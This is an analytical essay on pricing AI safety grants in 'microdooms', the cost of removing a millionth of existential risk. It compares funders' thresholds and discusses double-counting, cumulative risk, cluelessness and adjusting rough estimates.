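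Oddly, this method makes a funder reject more projects the higher it thinks the risk is. With the same $9 billion, a funder who puts the risk at 7% can pay $129,000 per microdoom, while one who puts it at 30% can pay only $30,000, because the money has to cover more risk. The threshold also rises with the money available. At a risk of 18.5%, the midpoint of NunoSempere's range, it would reach $270,000 if funders had $50 billion. That sum is no longer far-fetched if AI wealth adds $40 billion a year to American philanthropy.

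NunoSempere sets the maximum by imagining the largest effort humanity could plausibly make against a threat like misaligned AI. The effort employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. With 32 million people paid $63,000 a year for 16 years, it would cost $32 trillion, or $32 million per microdoom. If a project costs more than this per microdoom, the same approach couldn't solve the problem even with most of the world's help, which NunoSempere takes as a sign of gross inefficiency.

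The argument for the maximum is weaker for small projects. A clever $50,000 project might be worth doing even if it would be impossible to repeat a million times. But such a project would probably be cheap per microdoom, so it would pass anyway. The maximum mainly rules out projects that are expensive even by their supporters' estimates.

Impact List, a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do, reportedly used $1.2 million per microdoom for AI safety in July 2026. This is an estimate of what donations achieve, and visitors can change it. AI models produced most of the site's estimates, mainly by combining earlier research from effective altruists, so its closeness to Zhang's $1 million is weak evidence for either figure.

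| Figure | Dollars per microdoom | Reasoning | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, ambitious threshold | $54,000 | All the field's money divided by all the risk | Going rate |
| NunoSempere, AI safety community | $267,000 (median) | The community's cost divided by its effect | Going rate |
| Impact List, 2026 | $1.2 million | AI-written synthesis of earlier estimates | Estimated cost |
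| Zhang, 2021 | $1 million to $10 million | Worked backwards from one unnamed project | Going rate |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | $5 million (stricter: $1 million) | Rough median, probably related to Zhang's | Going rate |
| NunoSempere, maximum threshold | About $30 million | Largest effort humanity could make | Upper limit on the going rate |
| A reader's reply to Zhang, 2021 | $35 million | Cost of saving people alive today | Charity equivalent |
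| Jurkovic | $40 million | 8,000 lives at $5,000 each | Charity equivalent |
| Open Philanthropy | $200 million | Research on faster pandemic response | Conservative floor |
| NunoSempere's own reply to Zhang, 2021 | $700 million or more | Thresholds used for near-term causes | Unclear |
| Jones, baseline case | $12.4 billion | A year's GDP cuts the risk by a quarter | Assumed cost for a whole country |

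The going rates alone range from $54,000 to $10 million, a factor of almost 200. They come from only two people and one organisation, and NunoSempere's two lowest figures are based on guesses about total risk and the field's total effect. A funder could reasonably use any of these rates, so it should at least check whether switching to another would change its decision.

### A figure in the wrong unit

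NunoSempere's list of past prices also includes one from Rethink Priorities' model for comparing causes, in which a large project cuts existential risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion. NunoSempere gives this as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the correct range is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, or $1.3 million to $3.3 million per microdoom.

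Dividing the cost by 5,000, the number of microdooms in 0.5%, gives the published range. Most likely, somebody calculated a price per microdoom from a slightly different reduction and labelled it as a price per basis point.

The mistake would change a funder's decision. At $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, the project costs less than the ambitious threshold of $5.4 million, and a funder who followed NunoSempere's advice would support it enthusiastically. At the correct price, it costs 25 to 62 times that threshold. That price assumes the 0.6% is an absolute reduction in risk. If it were a relative cut in a 10% risk, the price would be ten times higher, at $13 million to $33 million per microdoom, and the project might exceed the maximum threshold too.

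### Testing the imagined tool

At $167,000 per microdoom, the tool doesn't meet the ambitious threshold but beats Zhang's $1 million. It also beats the $267,000 benchmark for the AI safety community, which NunoSempere treats as something a funder can always buy instead, for example by supporting a training programme like MATS. Once we count the harms, the private version costs $278,000 per microdoom and narrowly misses that benchmark. If the benchmark itself needs no deduction for harm, the funder would do slightly better to support the training programme.

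The funder also has to compare means with means and medians with medians. Comparing the tool's mean of $49,000 with the community's median of $267,000 would make the tool look more than five times as good as the benchmark, but the factor is about 1.5 when both figures are means or both are medians.

A funder that applies a threshold also tends to approve projects whose costs the evaluator has underestimated. Suppose a funder will pay $1 million per microdoom and receives a hundred proposals that would really cost $2 million per microdoom. If its estimates are as uncertain as the one in the five-input example, about a third of the proposals will appear to cost less than $1 million per microdoom. The funder will approve those and reject the others, although all hundred exceed the threshold by the same amount.

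Jurkovic met a version of this objection after suggesting that GiveWell would recommend almost nothing but AI safety organisations if it wanted to save as many lives as possible. A reader pointed to a 2011 article by Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, on why a donor can't take such estimates literally. Karnofsky's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement of what projects of this kind usually achieve. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should be to the usual figure. If both are lognormal:

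**adjusted cost = usual cost × (estimated cost ÷ usual cost)^w**

Here w is the variance of true costs between projects, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error. Both variances are calculated on the natural logarithm of cost. Suppose similar projects usually cost $2 million per microdoom, with a variance of 1. The error in the five-input estimate has a variance of about 2.5, so w is 1 ÷ 3.5, or 0.29. This raises the tool's estimate from $167,000 to about $980,000, which only just meets Zhang's lower price.

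The $2 million and the variance of 1 are invented, and nobody has a record of what AI safety projects cost per microdoom. A funder who expected most projects to achieve nothing would make a larger adjustment. The reader also noted that health charities get much quicker and clearer feedback on their estimates than AI safety organisations. An AI safety funder therefore has to be even more cautious with its numbers than GiveWell.

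### What funders say they do

No major funder of AI safety appears to publish a limit in dollars per microdoom. Coefficient Giving, the largest, describes its current practice in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and staff have cut steps for grants that are "clearly above our bar".

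Coefficient Giving doesn't say where that bar is or what it measures, although its health programmes have published both a unit and a minimum return per dollar. The leader of the AI and biosecurity work says the aim is impact, and treats the amount of money committed as a sign that staff are finding good opportunities, but that amount also depends on how much they have to spend.

An outsider can still ask what different thresholds would require of a budget this size:

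| Price per microdoom | Microdooms that $1 billion has to avert | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| $54,000 | 18,500 | 1.85 percentage points |
| $267,000 | 3,750 | 0.37 percentage points |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 0.1 percentage points |
| $10 million | 100 | 0.01 percentage points |

Few people would believe that a single year's grants cut existential risk by nearly two percentage points, so the budget as a whole probably can't meet the ambitious threshold. A cut of a tenth of a point is easier to believe, at least for someone who puts the risk at 10% or more. Coefficient Giving can use this comparison to check quickly whether its own price is credible, though the comparison doesn't show which price it uses.

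Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates, according to a staff member who replied to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) but didn't specify the unit. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, said in the same discussion that Longview and Open Philanthropy could show their analyses to their own donors and had little reason to publish them, because they would receive money either way and publication would expose them to criticism.

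Manifund published the comparison of video channels in viewer-minutes, but Austin said in April 2026 that it had nothing similar planned. He had earlier suggested that such work is rare because few people are good at it, and those who are would have to criticise colleagues in a small field where people usually share opinions by word of mouth.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several evaluators how much they would value each additional dollar to each applicant, and software uses their answers to propose how to divide the money. The answers are relative values, so an evaluator can take part without estimating risk.

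The Long-Term Future Fund relied mainly on its managers' judgement. One manager informally gave Zhang a price similar to Zhang's own. But when the managers asked donors for money, they stressed the gaps the fund filled, such as support for independent researchers and people changing careers. They calculated that $1 million would pay for about ten years of one person's work, and left donors to judge how that work would affect risk.

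NunoSempere decided against using the fund as a benchmark because its managers spent about an hour on each grant, its results varied greatly from year to year, and each additional dollar achieved less than the last.

Funders who use each other as benchmarks can end up waiting for one another to fund a project. If two funders agree on the best project but disagree on the second-best, each would prefer the other to fund the best one so that it can spend its own money on its second choice. Each may also take the other's hesitation as a sign that the project is flawed.

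Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, explains its choices more fully than most funders. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) covers five grants totaling about $1.16 million. The largest, $500,000 to FAR.AI, pays for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office needed these tests before its enforcement powers took effect in August. After earlier tests by FAR.AI, Google built its own manipulation tests and made its Gemini models much less willing to promote mass violence.

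Founders Pledge justifies the grants by the gaps they fill and the deadlines they meet. A donor can check the gaps and deadlines, which correspond to the adoption and timing steps of a longer calculation. To compare the FAR.AI grant with another grant at Zhang's price of $1 million per microdoom, the donor would still have to judge whether better manipulation tests avert half a microdoom.

Zhang's proposed fund would have made applicants answer that kind of question. It would have made grants of $30,000 to $10 million to projects that could, if all went well, cut existential risk by at least one basis point, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Zhang complained that people proposing projects rarely explained clearly how their work would reduce risk, and never estimated by how much. But Zhang intended the fund mainly for other dangers, such as pandemics, because it was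 so unclear what would help with AI. Six months after proposing the fund, Zhang had no plans to launch it.

### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

GiveWell publishes its calculations, and donors can compare its charities with a common benchmark. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* describes grants at six times that benchmark as some of the best value an ordinary donor can find. When Trazzi asked in September 2025 whether anything similar existed for AI safety, Michael Dickens replied that nothing did. He said that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour, and that a rough estimate would depend on invented inputs that readers would dispute, but he still thought people should make more of these estimates.

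Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before moving to Open Philanthropy's AI safety team, added some practical reasons. Estimates for AI safety go out of date quickly, because a line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its expected value after an election. GiveWell can rely on studies that take much longer, such as one Zabel cited that took about eight years from start to publication.

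Zabel also thought there were probably far fewer small and medium-sized donors who would act on published ratings, which makes the ratings less useful. Comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities also raises philosophical questions, such as how much future people matter and how many there will be.

These are good reasons not to maintain a public list of ratings, but they apply less to estimates a funder makes for its own use. A funder decides on most grants once, so an estimate only has to be current on that day. A funder that has already set the money aside for AI safety can also leave out the comparison with malaria nets. The shortage of interested donors may not last, now that Anthropic has gone public and many of its employees have money to give away. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested a format that might suit these donors, in which an evaluator states a set of assumptions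 and estimates what an extra million dollars would achieve if those assumptions are true.

Critics of current practice want funders to write down more of their reasoning. NunoSempere objects that expert intuition depends on an implicit bar. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the funder doubted the team, the importance of the problem or the price, and no one can tell whether two grantmakers at the same organisation apply the same standard.

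Whether fixing this is worth the time depends on the size of the grant. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it approved an initial $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Modelling every small grant in detail would slow it down for little benefit. But it recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, in its largest AI safety grant so far. At $1 million per microdoom, that grant has to avert 160 microdooms. Spending a few days writing down why it might do so would add almost nothing to the cost.

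## Whether risk units can be added up and shared

If the $160 million grant to Resolution averts 160 microdooms and a second grant averts 40, the total is 200 only when each grant achieves as much alongside the other as it would alone. Two readers who accept the same total can still mean different things by it if they disagree about how long humanity will stay in danger or which futures are worth saving.

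### Safeguards that overlap

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and three safeguards would each stop half of the catastrophes that reach it. They might be tests before release, monitoring during use and a reliable way to shut a system down. Any one of them alone would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, which is worth 10 percentage points. Three evaluators who each study one safeguard would claim 30 points between them, more than the whole risk. With all three in place, the remaining risk is:

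**20% × ½ × ½ × ½ = 2.5%**

Together they remove 17.5 points. How much of that each one gets depends on what the evaluator assumes about the other two:

| How the evaluator credits each safeguard | Tests | Monitoring | Shutdown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if it were the only one | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| In the order they arrive | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| As if it arrived last | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
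| Shapley value (average over all orders) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 17.5 |

Only the second and fourth rows divide up the true total, so a funder reporting what a set of grants achieved should use one of those. A funder deciding whether to pay for the shutdown mechanism needs a different figure. The mechanism is worth 2.5 points if developers will adopt tests and monitoring anyway, and 10 if they will adopt neither.

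Overlap of this kind hardly matters for small grants if each one reduces the risk independently of the others. Starting from the same 20% risk, a hundred grants that would each avert 100 microdooms alone would together avert about 9,760, so adding them up to 10,000 overstates the total by only 2.5%. But if two teams build the same test, the second test adds nothing, however small the grants are.

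### Grants that need each other

The error can also run the other way. Suppose nobody will adopt the imagined testing tool without a campaign to persuade developers, and the campaign has nothing to promote without the tool. Together they avert six microdooms. An evaluator who assesses either project as if the other won't happen will report zero, and a funder relying on those reports will miss a good opportunity. If each project's evaluator instead assumes that the other will go ahead, each will report six, for a total of 12.

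The funder can avoid both mistakes by treating the pair as one project. If the tool costs $300,000 and the campaign $200,000, together they avert six microdooms at about $83,000 each. If someone else has already paid for the campaign, funding the tool averts all six, at $50,000 each.

Work on separate dangers has a milder form of the same property, because humanity has to survive all of them. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each carry an independent 10% risk, so the chance of surviving both is 81%. Removing either danger raises it to 90%, a gain of nine points, while removing both gains 19 points, one more than the sum of the separate gains. The effect is much larger when the risks are higher. If each is 90%, the chance of surviving both is 1%. Removing one danger still gains nine points, but removing both gains 99. Someone who thinks AI safety requires solving several hard problems at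 once can therefore see little value in progress on any one of them and still think the whole effort worthwhile.

### A test for a portfolio

However the credit is divided, grants can't together remove more risk than there is to remove. This gives a simple check on a set of claims:

**sum of microdooms claimed ≤ starting risk × largest share the field could remove × 1,000,000**

Claimed risk reductions can be added up only if they all use the same starting risk and cover the same period, and grants that add risk must count as negative. Suppose the risk from AI is 10%, and the whole field could remove at most a fifth of it over the next decade, which is two percentage points, or 20,000 microdooms. If the reductions claimed for the decade's grants add up to 50,000 microdooms and are meant as shares of one total, they are on average at least 2.5 times too high. A funder with no reason to doubt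 some claims more than others could multiply each by 0.4.

The test has to include other funders' grants. A funder with a tenth of the field's money might claim 15,000 microdooms, which is under the limit of 20,000 but leaves only 5,000 for the other nine-tenths of the money. The funder would then have to explain why its grants were 27 times as cost-effective as everyone else's.

Claims can fail the test even when each is correct on its own. Each evaluator of the three safeguards was right that one safeguard alone would remove 10 points, but adding the three figures was an error. Adding figures from the logarithmic career model can cause the same error. Under that model, one newcomer to a field of 350 people averts about 50 microdooms. Fellowships expected to train up to 2,500 people in 2026, who would avert 125,000 microdooms at 50 each. But if all 2,500 joined the field, the total on the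 model's curve would be only 36,400, because each newcomer lowers the value of the next.

Passing this test is weak evidence that the claims are right. The double-counted tool and campaign would add only 12 microdooms to a total that is allowed to reach 20,000, so the test would be unlikely to reveal the error.

### What a shared unit leaves out

Jurkovic has argued that microdooms are useful partly because people can compare grants without agreeing on the value of the future. That value is hard to agree on. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports that the philosopher William MacAskill has described a future with 50 quadrillion more people on Earth, and that a demographic projection based on falling birth rates gives 20 to 30 billion. Two donors who used these figures to measure grants in future lives would differ by a factor of about two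 million. But if they agree that one grant averts three microdooms and another averts one, both should think the first is three times as good, because each donor applies one value of the future to both grants.

A reader replied that people can also disagree about the number of microdooms. A microdoom is strictly a change in total risk over all of the future, so the number depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. The reader suggested that someone who expects the danger to pass 100 times sooner than another person does might credit the same work with 100 times as many microdooms.

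The actual gap depends on how dangerous the later centuries are. The imagined tool averts 1.8 microdooms of this century's risk, before counting any harm. To find its effect on total risk, an evaluator multiplies by the chance that humanity survives every later dangerous century:

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Microdooms averted if each later one carries a 20% risk | Microdooms averted if each later one carries a 1% risk |
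|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 1.49 |
| 100 | Less than a billionth | 0.67 |

If the danger lasts 100 centuries instead of one, the tool is 2.7 times less effective at a 1% risk per century, and about four billion times less effective at 20%. Two people could therefore agree about everything the tool does before 2100 and still disagree about its cost per microdoom. Someone who expects the danger to last 20 centuries, with a 20% risk in each, would put the cost at $11.6 million, which is above all the going rates in the previous section. Someone who thinks the danger will end this century would put it at $167,000.

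### Thorstad's argument about cumulative risk

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks that many published arguments for reducing existential risk confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all of them. If the risk per century is constant, then over N centuries:

**cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − risk per century)^N**

One of Thorstad's targets is Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or a hundredth of a microdoom, is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives, and multiplying by 10⁻⁸ gives 100 million. But the cut has to be in cumulative risk over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk has to average less than about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad's figure is 1.6,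 which seems to be a small slip.) Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, around 100,000 times as high.

A reduction in total risk across all future centuries may sound tiny but require making every one of them extraordinarily safe, which no grant today can do. Thorstad recommends studying the risk in this century and the next few, which people alive today have some control over.

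The argument is much weaker if the danger is temporary. On the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. Reducing this century's risk by one microdoom then reduces total risk by nearly as much. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of risk usually weaken the case for reducing it. In the later paper, Thorstad treats the time of perils hypothesis as the only clearly viable way for a pessimist to give risk reduction astronomical value. A funder who uses a 20% AI risk and counts all of humanity's future therefore needs a reason to expect very low risk afterwards.

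Models with constant risk also make a strong assumption. Muñoz Morán's technical report for Rethink Priorities, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, includes a time of perils followed by a permanent risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* points out that this leaves a chance of only about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving another million years. The model therefore assumes, before any grant is evaluated, that a long-lived civilisation is almost impossible.

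### Why a pessimist's microdooms may be worth less

Thorstad's calculations also imply that a microdoom's value depends on the starting risk a person gives. Suppose the risk per century, r, is constant and each century of survival is equally valuable. Averting one microdoom of this century's risk is then worth a millionth of 1 ÷ r centuries. A microdoom is worth less when the risk is higher, because humanity can expect fewer further centuries if it survives this one.

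Consider a programme that cuts only this century's risk, by 1% in relative terms:

| Risk per century | Microdooms averted this century | Value of each, in time at today's quality of life | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 4.4 hours | 1 year |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 1 year |
| 1% | 100 | 3.7 days | 1 year |

The pessimist in the top row credits the programme with 20 times as many microdooms as the optimist in the bottom row, but values each one a twentieth as much. Both should therefore be willing to pay the same amount for the programme, and a shared limit in dollars per microdoom would lead the pessimist to pay too much or the optimist too little. On a time of perils view, the pessimist's extra microdooms do add value, because each one raises the chance of reaching the same long, safe future.

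Dangers other than AI also lower the value of a microdoom. Thorstad reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One version of the original estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad allows for a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost becomes $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. The benchmark for the best health charities is about $100.

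Donors who measure in microdooms still have to settle how long the danger will last, but not how the future's value will grow. Both assumptions make a large difference in Muñoz Morán's figures for a five-year relative cut of one part in 10,000 in the risk of extinction. If the risk and the value of each year stay constant, the cut is worth about 4.4 hours of the world as it is now. In a time of perils it is worth about 3.2 days, or 18 times as much. If the value of each year also grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space, the cut is worth about 54,600 years, a further factor of six million.

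People using the units could count only the risk up to a fixed date, such as 2100. Each reader could then multiply by their own estimate of the chance that humanity survives the risks after that date. The multiplier would be the same for every grant that affects only the risk before 2100, so it wouldn't change how those grants rank. It could change the ranking if some grants have effects that last for centuries. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else would often have done the same thing later. If so, a fixed date works for comparing most grants with each other, but a donor comparing them with malaria nets would still need the multiplier.

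### Survivals of unequal value

Even a reduction in total risk may not be worth a fixed amount. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) divides the value of an action into two parts, one from changing the chance of survival and one from changing how good the future is if humanity survives:

**change in value = change in chance of survival × value of the original future + new chance of survival × change in the future's value**

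Survival here means avoiding any existential catastrophe, not just extinction. In one example, terrorists could soon use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and governments can prevent this by forming a strong world government. This would cut the risk from 1% to zero, but the world would be more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future permanently 5% less valuable. If the original future is worth 100 units, forming the government gains 1 unit (0.01 × 100) and loses 5. A funder who counted only risk would record 10,000 microdooms averted, despite the net loss of 4 units.

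The same formula assigns value to work that a count of microdooms leaves out. If humanity has a 90% chance of survival, a project that makes the surviving future 1% better is worth as much as averting 9,000 microdooms, but it scores zero microdooms if it doesn't change the chance of survival.

This objection would matter little if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless. Bostrom suggested that the concept of existential risk is most useful in that case, and that good enough civilisations might all end up close to the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this is unlikely. A permanent dictator might never learn what is valuable, or might learn it and not care. Groups with different values might also divide up the available resources, leading to a future somewhere in between. For most grants, though, nobody knows whether they will make the future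 better or worse if humanity survives. The objection is strongest against projects like the world government, which reduce risk by concentrating power.

The danger humanity escapes may also be evidence of what people are like. *Which World Gets Saved* (trammell, 2018) supposes that human violence might either fade away or keep returning as long as people exist. A world that needs saving from nuclear war is more likely to be one where violence keeps returning, and its future may be worse. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world. One microdoom averted by deflecting asteroids could therefore be worth more than one averted by preventing war.

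This could change a decision. Suppose the future is worth 100 units after a narrowly averted AI catastrophe and 60 after a narrowly averted war. A grant that averts 10 microdooms of AI risk then beats one that averts 15 microdooms of war risk, by 1,000 to 900. These values are invented, and there is no obvious source for real ones. One commenter guessed that careful analysis would favour work on AI risk over work on nuclear risk and, within AI safety, would count against methods that might produce an "almost aligned" system. Another, Lukas Gloor, had often used this kind of reasoning and wasn't sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

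Neither form of the objection affects the choice between two tools that test for the same danger, because both save the same kinds of world. But a funder comparing AI safety with nuclear disarmament, or a technical grant with one that would centralise control of AI, can't rely on microdooms alone.

### When no single probability is defensible

Published estimates of AI risk differ by factors of hundreds, and estimates of how much a tool reduces that risk in relative terms are mostly guesses. Some philosophers conclude that a careful person shouldn't always have a precise probability. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that it can be indeterminate whether one outcome is more likely than another. People who hold this view often represent a belief as a set of probabilities. They might say that the chance of a grant doing good is anything from 45% to 65%, without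 treating the middle of that range as more accurate than the ends.

Suppose that a grant will avert 10 microdooms if it does good and add 10 if it does harm, and that the probability of its doing good is somewhere between 45% and 65%. Its expected effect is three microdooms averted at 65% and one added at 45%. Under a common rule called maximality, a funder should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. The rule therefore favours neither making the grant nor refusing it. If the range were 55% to 65%, the expected effect would be between one and three microdooms averted, and the funder should prefer making the grant. The rule fails to favour either option only when the range includes the break-even probability, which here is 50%.

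Which input is imprecise also matters. Suppose a second grant has exactly twice the effect, good or bad, for the same price. If the funder can't say whether a good test removes 0.1% or 5% of the risk, the larger grant is still better, because it averts twice as much at every value. But if the funder can't say whether the work does more good than harm, the larger grant averts six microdooms at the 65% end of the range and adds two at the 45% end. It is better than the smaller grant at one end and worse at the other, so neither is preferred under maximality. Disputes about harmful safety research are therefore more damaging than disputes about how well tests work, because comparing similar grants helps when the size of the effect is unknown but not when its sign is.

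Philosophers call the broader problem cluelessness. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) illustrates it with a donor choosing between malaria nets and a charity that grants wishes to sick children. The nets do more good in the short run, but either donation also has effects far into the future. These later effects are unlikely to cancel out and probably matter more than the ones a donor can assess.

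Thorstad doubts that existential risk is an exception, even though people can identify today's dangers and work on them directly. If published models omit three factors that change their results by orders of magnitude, they probably omit others, and an evaluator can't put a range on a factor that nobody has thought of.

The title of *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* suggests another way to describe the same ignorance. A donor can have a precise but fragile probability, one that new evidence could easily move a long way. The donor with the 45% to 65% range would settle on a figure such as 55%, which gives an expected one microdoom averted, and would treat its fragility as a reason to investigate further. This lets the donor act now, but another donor could just as reasonably settle on 48% and refuse the grant, so the approach doesn't give donors a number they can share.

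### Karnofsky's objection to explicit estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky accepted the aim of doing the most expected good but argued that donors shouldn't rely on formulas full of guesses to achieve it. He began with practical problems. If someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, following the formula would mean letting the child drown. Charities would also have a reason to hide their results, since donors who go by the highest estimate don't penalise a lack of evidence.

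Karnofsky's remedy is to adjust estimates towards a usual result, as the previous section did for the tool. A website that ranks beers uses the simplest version, adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. The same method would give a new restaurant with three five-star reviews a score of 3.97, and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 a score of 4.70. Most people would choose the old one, although its raw average is lower.

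For charities, Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. If both the prior and the estimate's error follow a bell curve, the adjusted figure is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Take a prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X:

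**adjusted value = (X ÷ X²) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1)**

Above X = 1, a larger claim gives a smaller result. Suppose grants of a certain size usually avert close to zero microdooms, with a standard deviation of one:

| Microdooms claimed | Standard deviation of the error | Microdooms after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

The modest, better-supported claim ends up worth 100 times as much as the spectacular one. This result depends on a bell-curve prior, which makes very large effects almost impossible. If a few grants achieve hundreds of times as much as the rest, as many funders believe, a lognormal prior fits better. Under the lognormal formula in the previous section, the adjustment brings equally reliable estimates closer together without changing their order.

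Adjusting estimates toward the usual cost of similar projects can still change their order when they differ in reliability. Suppose similar projects usually cost $2 million per microdoom, with the same variance as before. A speculative project estimated at $100,000, with as much error as the five-input example, is adjusted to about $850,000. A well-studied project estimated at $400,000, with a fifth of that error variance, is adjusted to about $680,000, which makes it slightly better than the speculative one.

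The adjustment needs a prior, and Karnofsky admitted that nobody knows which average to use. An AI safety project could be grouped with other AI safety projects, with scientific research or with charity in general. People who choose different priors will get different numbers from the same evidence, so the adjustment adds another source of disagreement. Karnofsky trusted the intuitions behind the objection more than the formula.

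### Estimates for a stated worldview

One answer to these disagreements is to estimate a grant's effect under stated assumptions, as Neel Nanda proposed. In the discussion that Trazzi started, Nanda suggested grouping people's views about AI into a few worldviews and making a separate estimate for each.

Suppose a million dollars spent on testing tools cuts this century's AI risk by 0.006% in relative terms. The same money spent on an international inspection agency cuts it by only 0.002%, but does so in every dangerous century. All of these figures are invented:

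| Worldview | Microdooms averted by testing tools | Microdooms averted by the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk this century, then safety | 6 | 2 |
| 1% risk this century, then safety | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10% risk in each of ten centuries | 2.3 | 7.7 |

People with the first two worldviews differ tenfold about how much each grant achieves, but both should prefer the tools, while people with the third should prefer the agency. With a single table, all of them can find the best grant under their own worldview. One combined estimate would have hidden this from at least some of them.

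The table doesn't set a common limit on the cost per microdoom. Both grants meet a limit of $1 million per microdoom in the first row, but neither does in the second. A donor who is unsure which worldview is right has to weight them by probability. A donor deciding between the first and third rows should choose the tools if they give the first at least a 58% chance, and the agency otherwise. If they can't defend any such probability, the table helps only when the same grant is best in every row they take seriously.

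The number of worldviews also grows quickly. Three levels of risk, three estimates of how long the danger lasts and three views about its main source make 27 combinations, too many for a small funder to estimate every grant under each one. Nanda's proposal works best if most people's views fall into a few groups. Each figure in the table is also still a rough guess, so Karnofsky's objection applies within every row.

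### Rough numbers and rankings

Michael Dickens defends rough estimates, even though changing their inputs can completely change the results. As an example, in the discussion with Trazzi, he linked to his own comparison of AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark for AI models, with ordinary animal advocacy as ways to make a future superintelligent AI care about animals. He described its inputs as extremely made-up.

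About two hours later, Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the benchmark had cost around $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. Correcting the cost alone would make the benchmark look ten times as cost-effective. Nobody could have made this correction if Dickens had only said that the benchmark seemed promising. But it also required somebody who knew the cost, and no reader could have corrected the estimate of the benchmark's effect on a superintelligent AI in the same way.

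Rough numbers can also settle a choice when the gap between two grants is large enough. A funder might ignore the estimated totals and use them only to rank proposals. If each estimate is as uncertain as the five-input example, the chance of ranking two grants correctly depends on how different they really are:

| True ratio between the grants' effects per dollar | Chance of a correct ranking if the errors are independent | Chance if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
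|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 67% |
| 10 | 85% | 93% |
| 100 | 98% | 99.8% |

If two grants differ by a factor of two, the estimates rank them little better than a coin toss would, and a funder might as well go by the quality of the team. If they differ by a factor of a hundred, the ranking is reliable, even though either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Errors that the two estimates share have little effect on the ranking because they move both in the same direction, so ranking works best for similar grants and still works well when people disagree about the total risk or how long the danger will last.

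As with intermediate units, ranking grants is enough only for a funder that has to spend a fixed budget on AI safety. The top-ranked grant may still cost too much for the risk it averts, or even do harm.

A funder also can't rank the proposals once and work down the list, because grants overlap. Suppose it can afford two of three proposals. Funded alone, one test would avert six microdooms, a similar test five, and a project on a different danger three. The two tests rank highest, but if the first already catches most of what the second would find, the second might add only one microdoom, for a total of seven. Funding the first test and the project on the other danger would avert about nine. After choosing each grant, the funder has to estimate again how much each remaining proposal would add.
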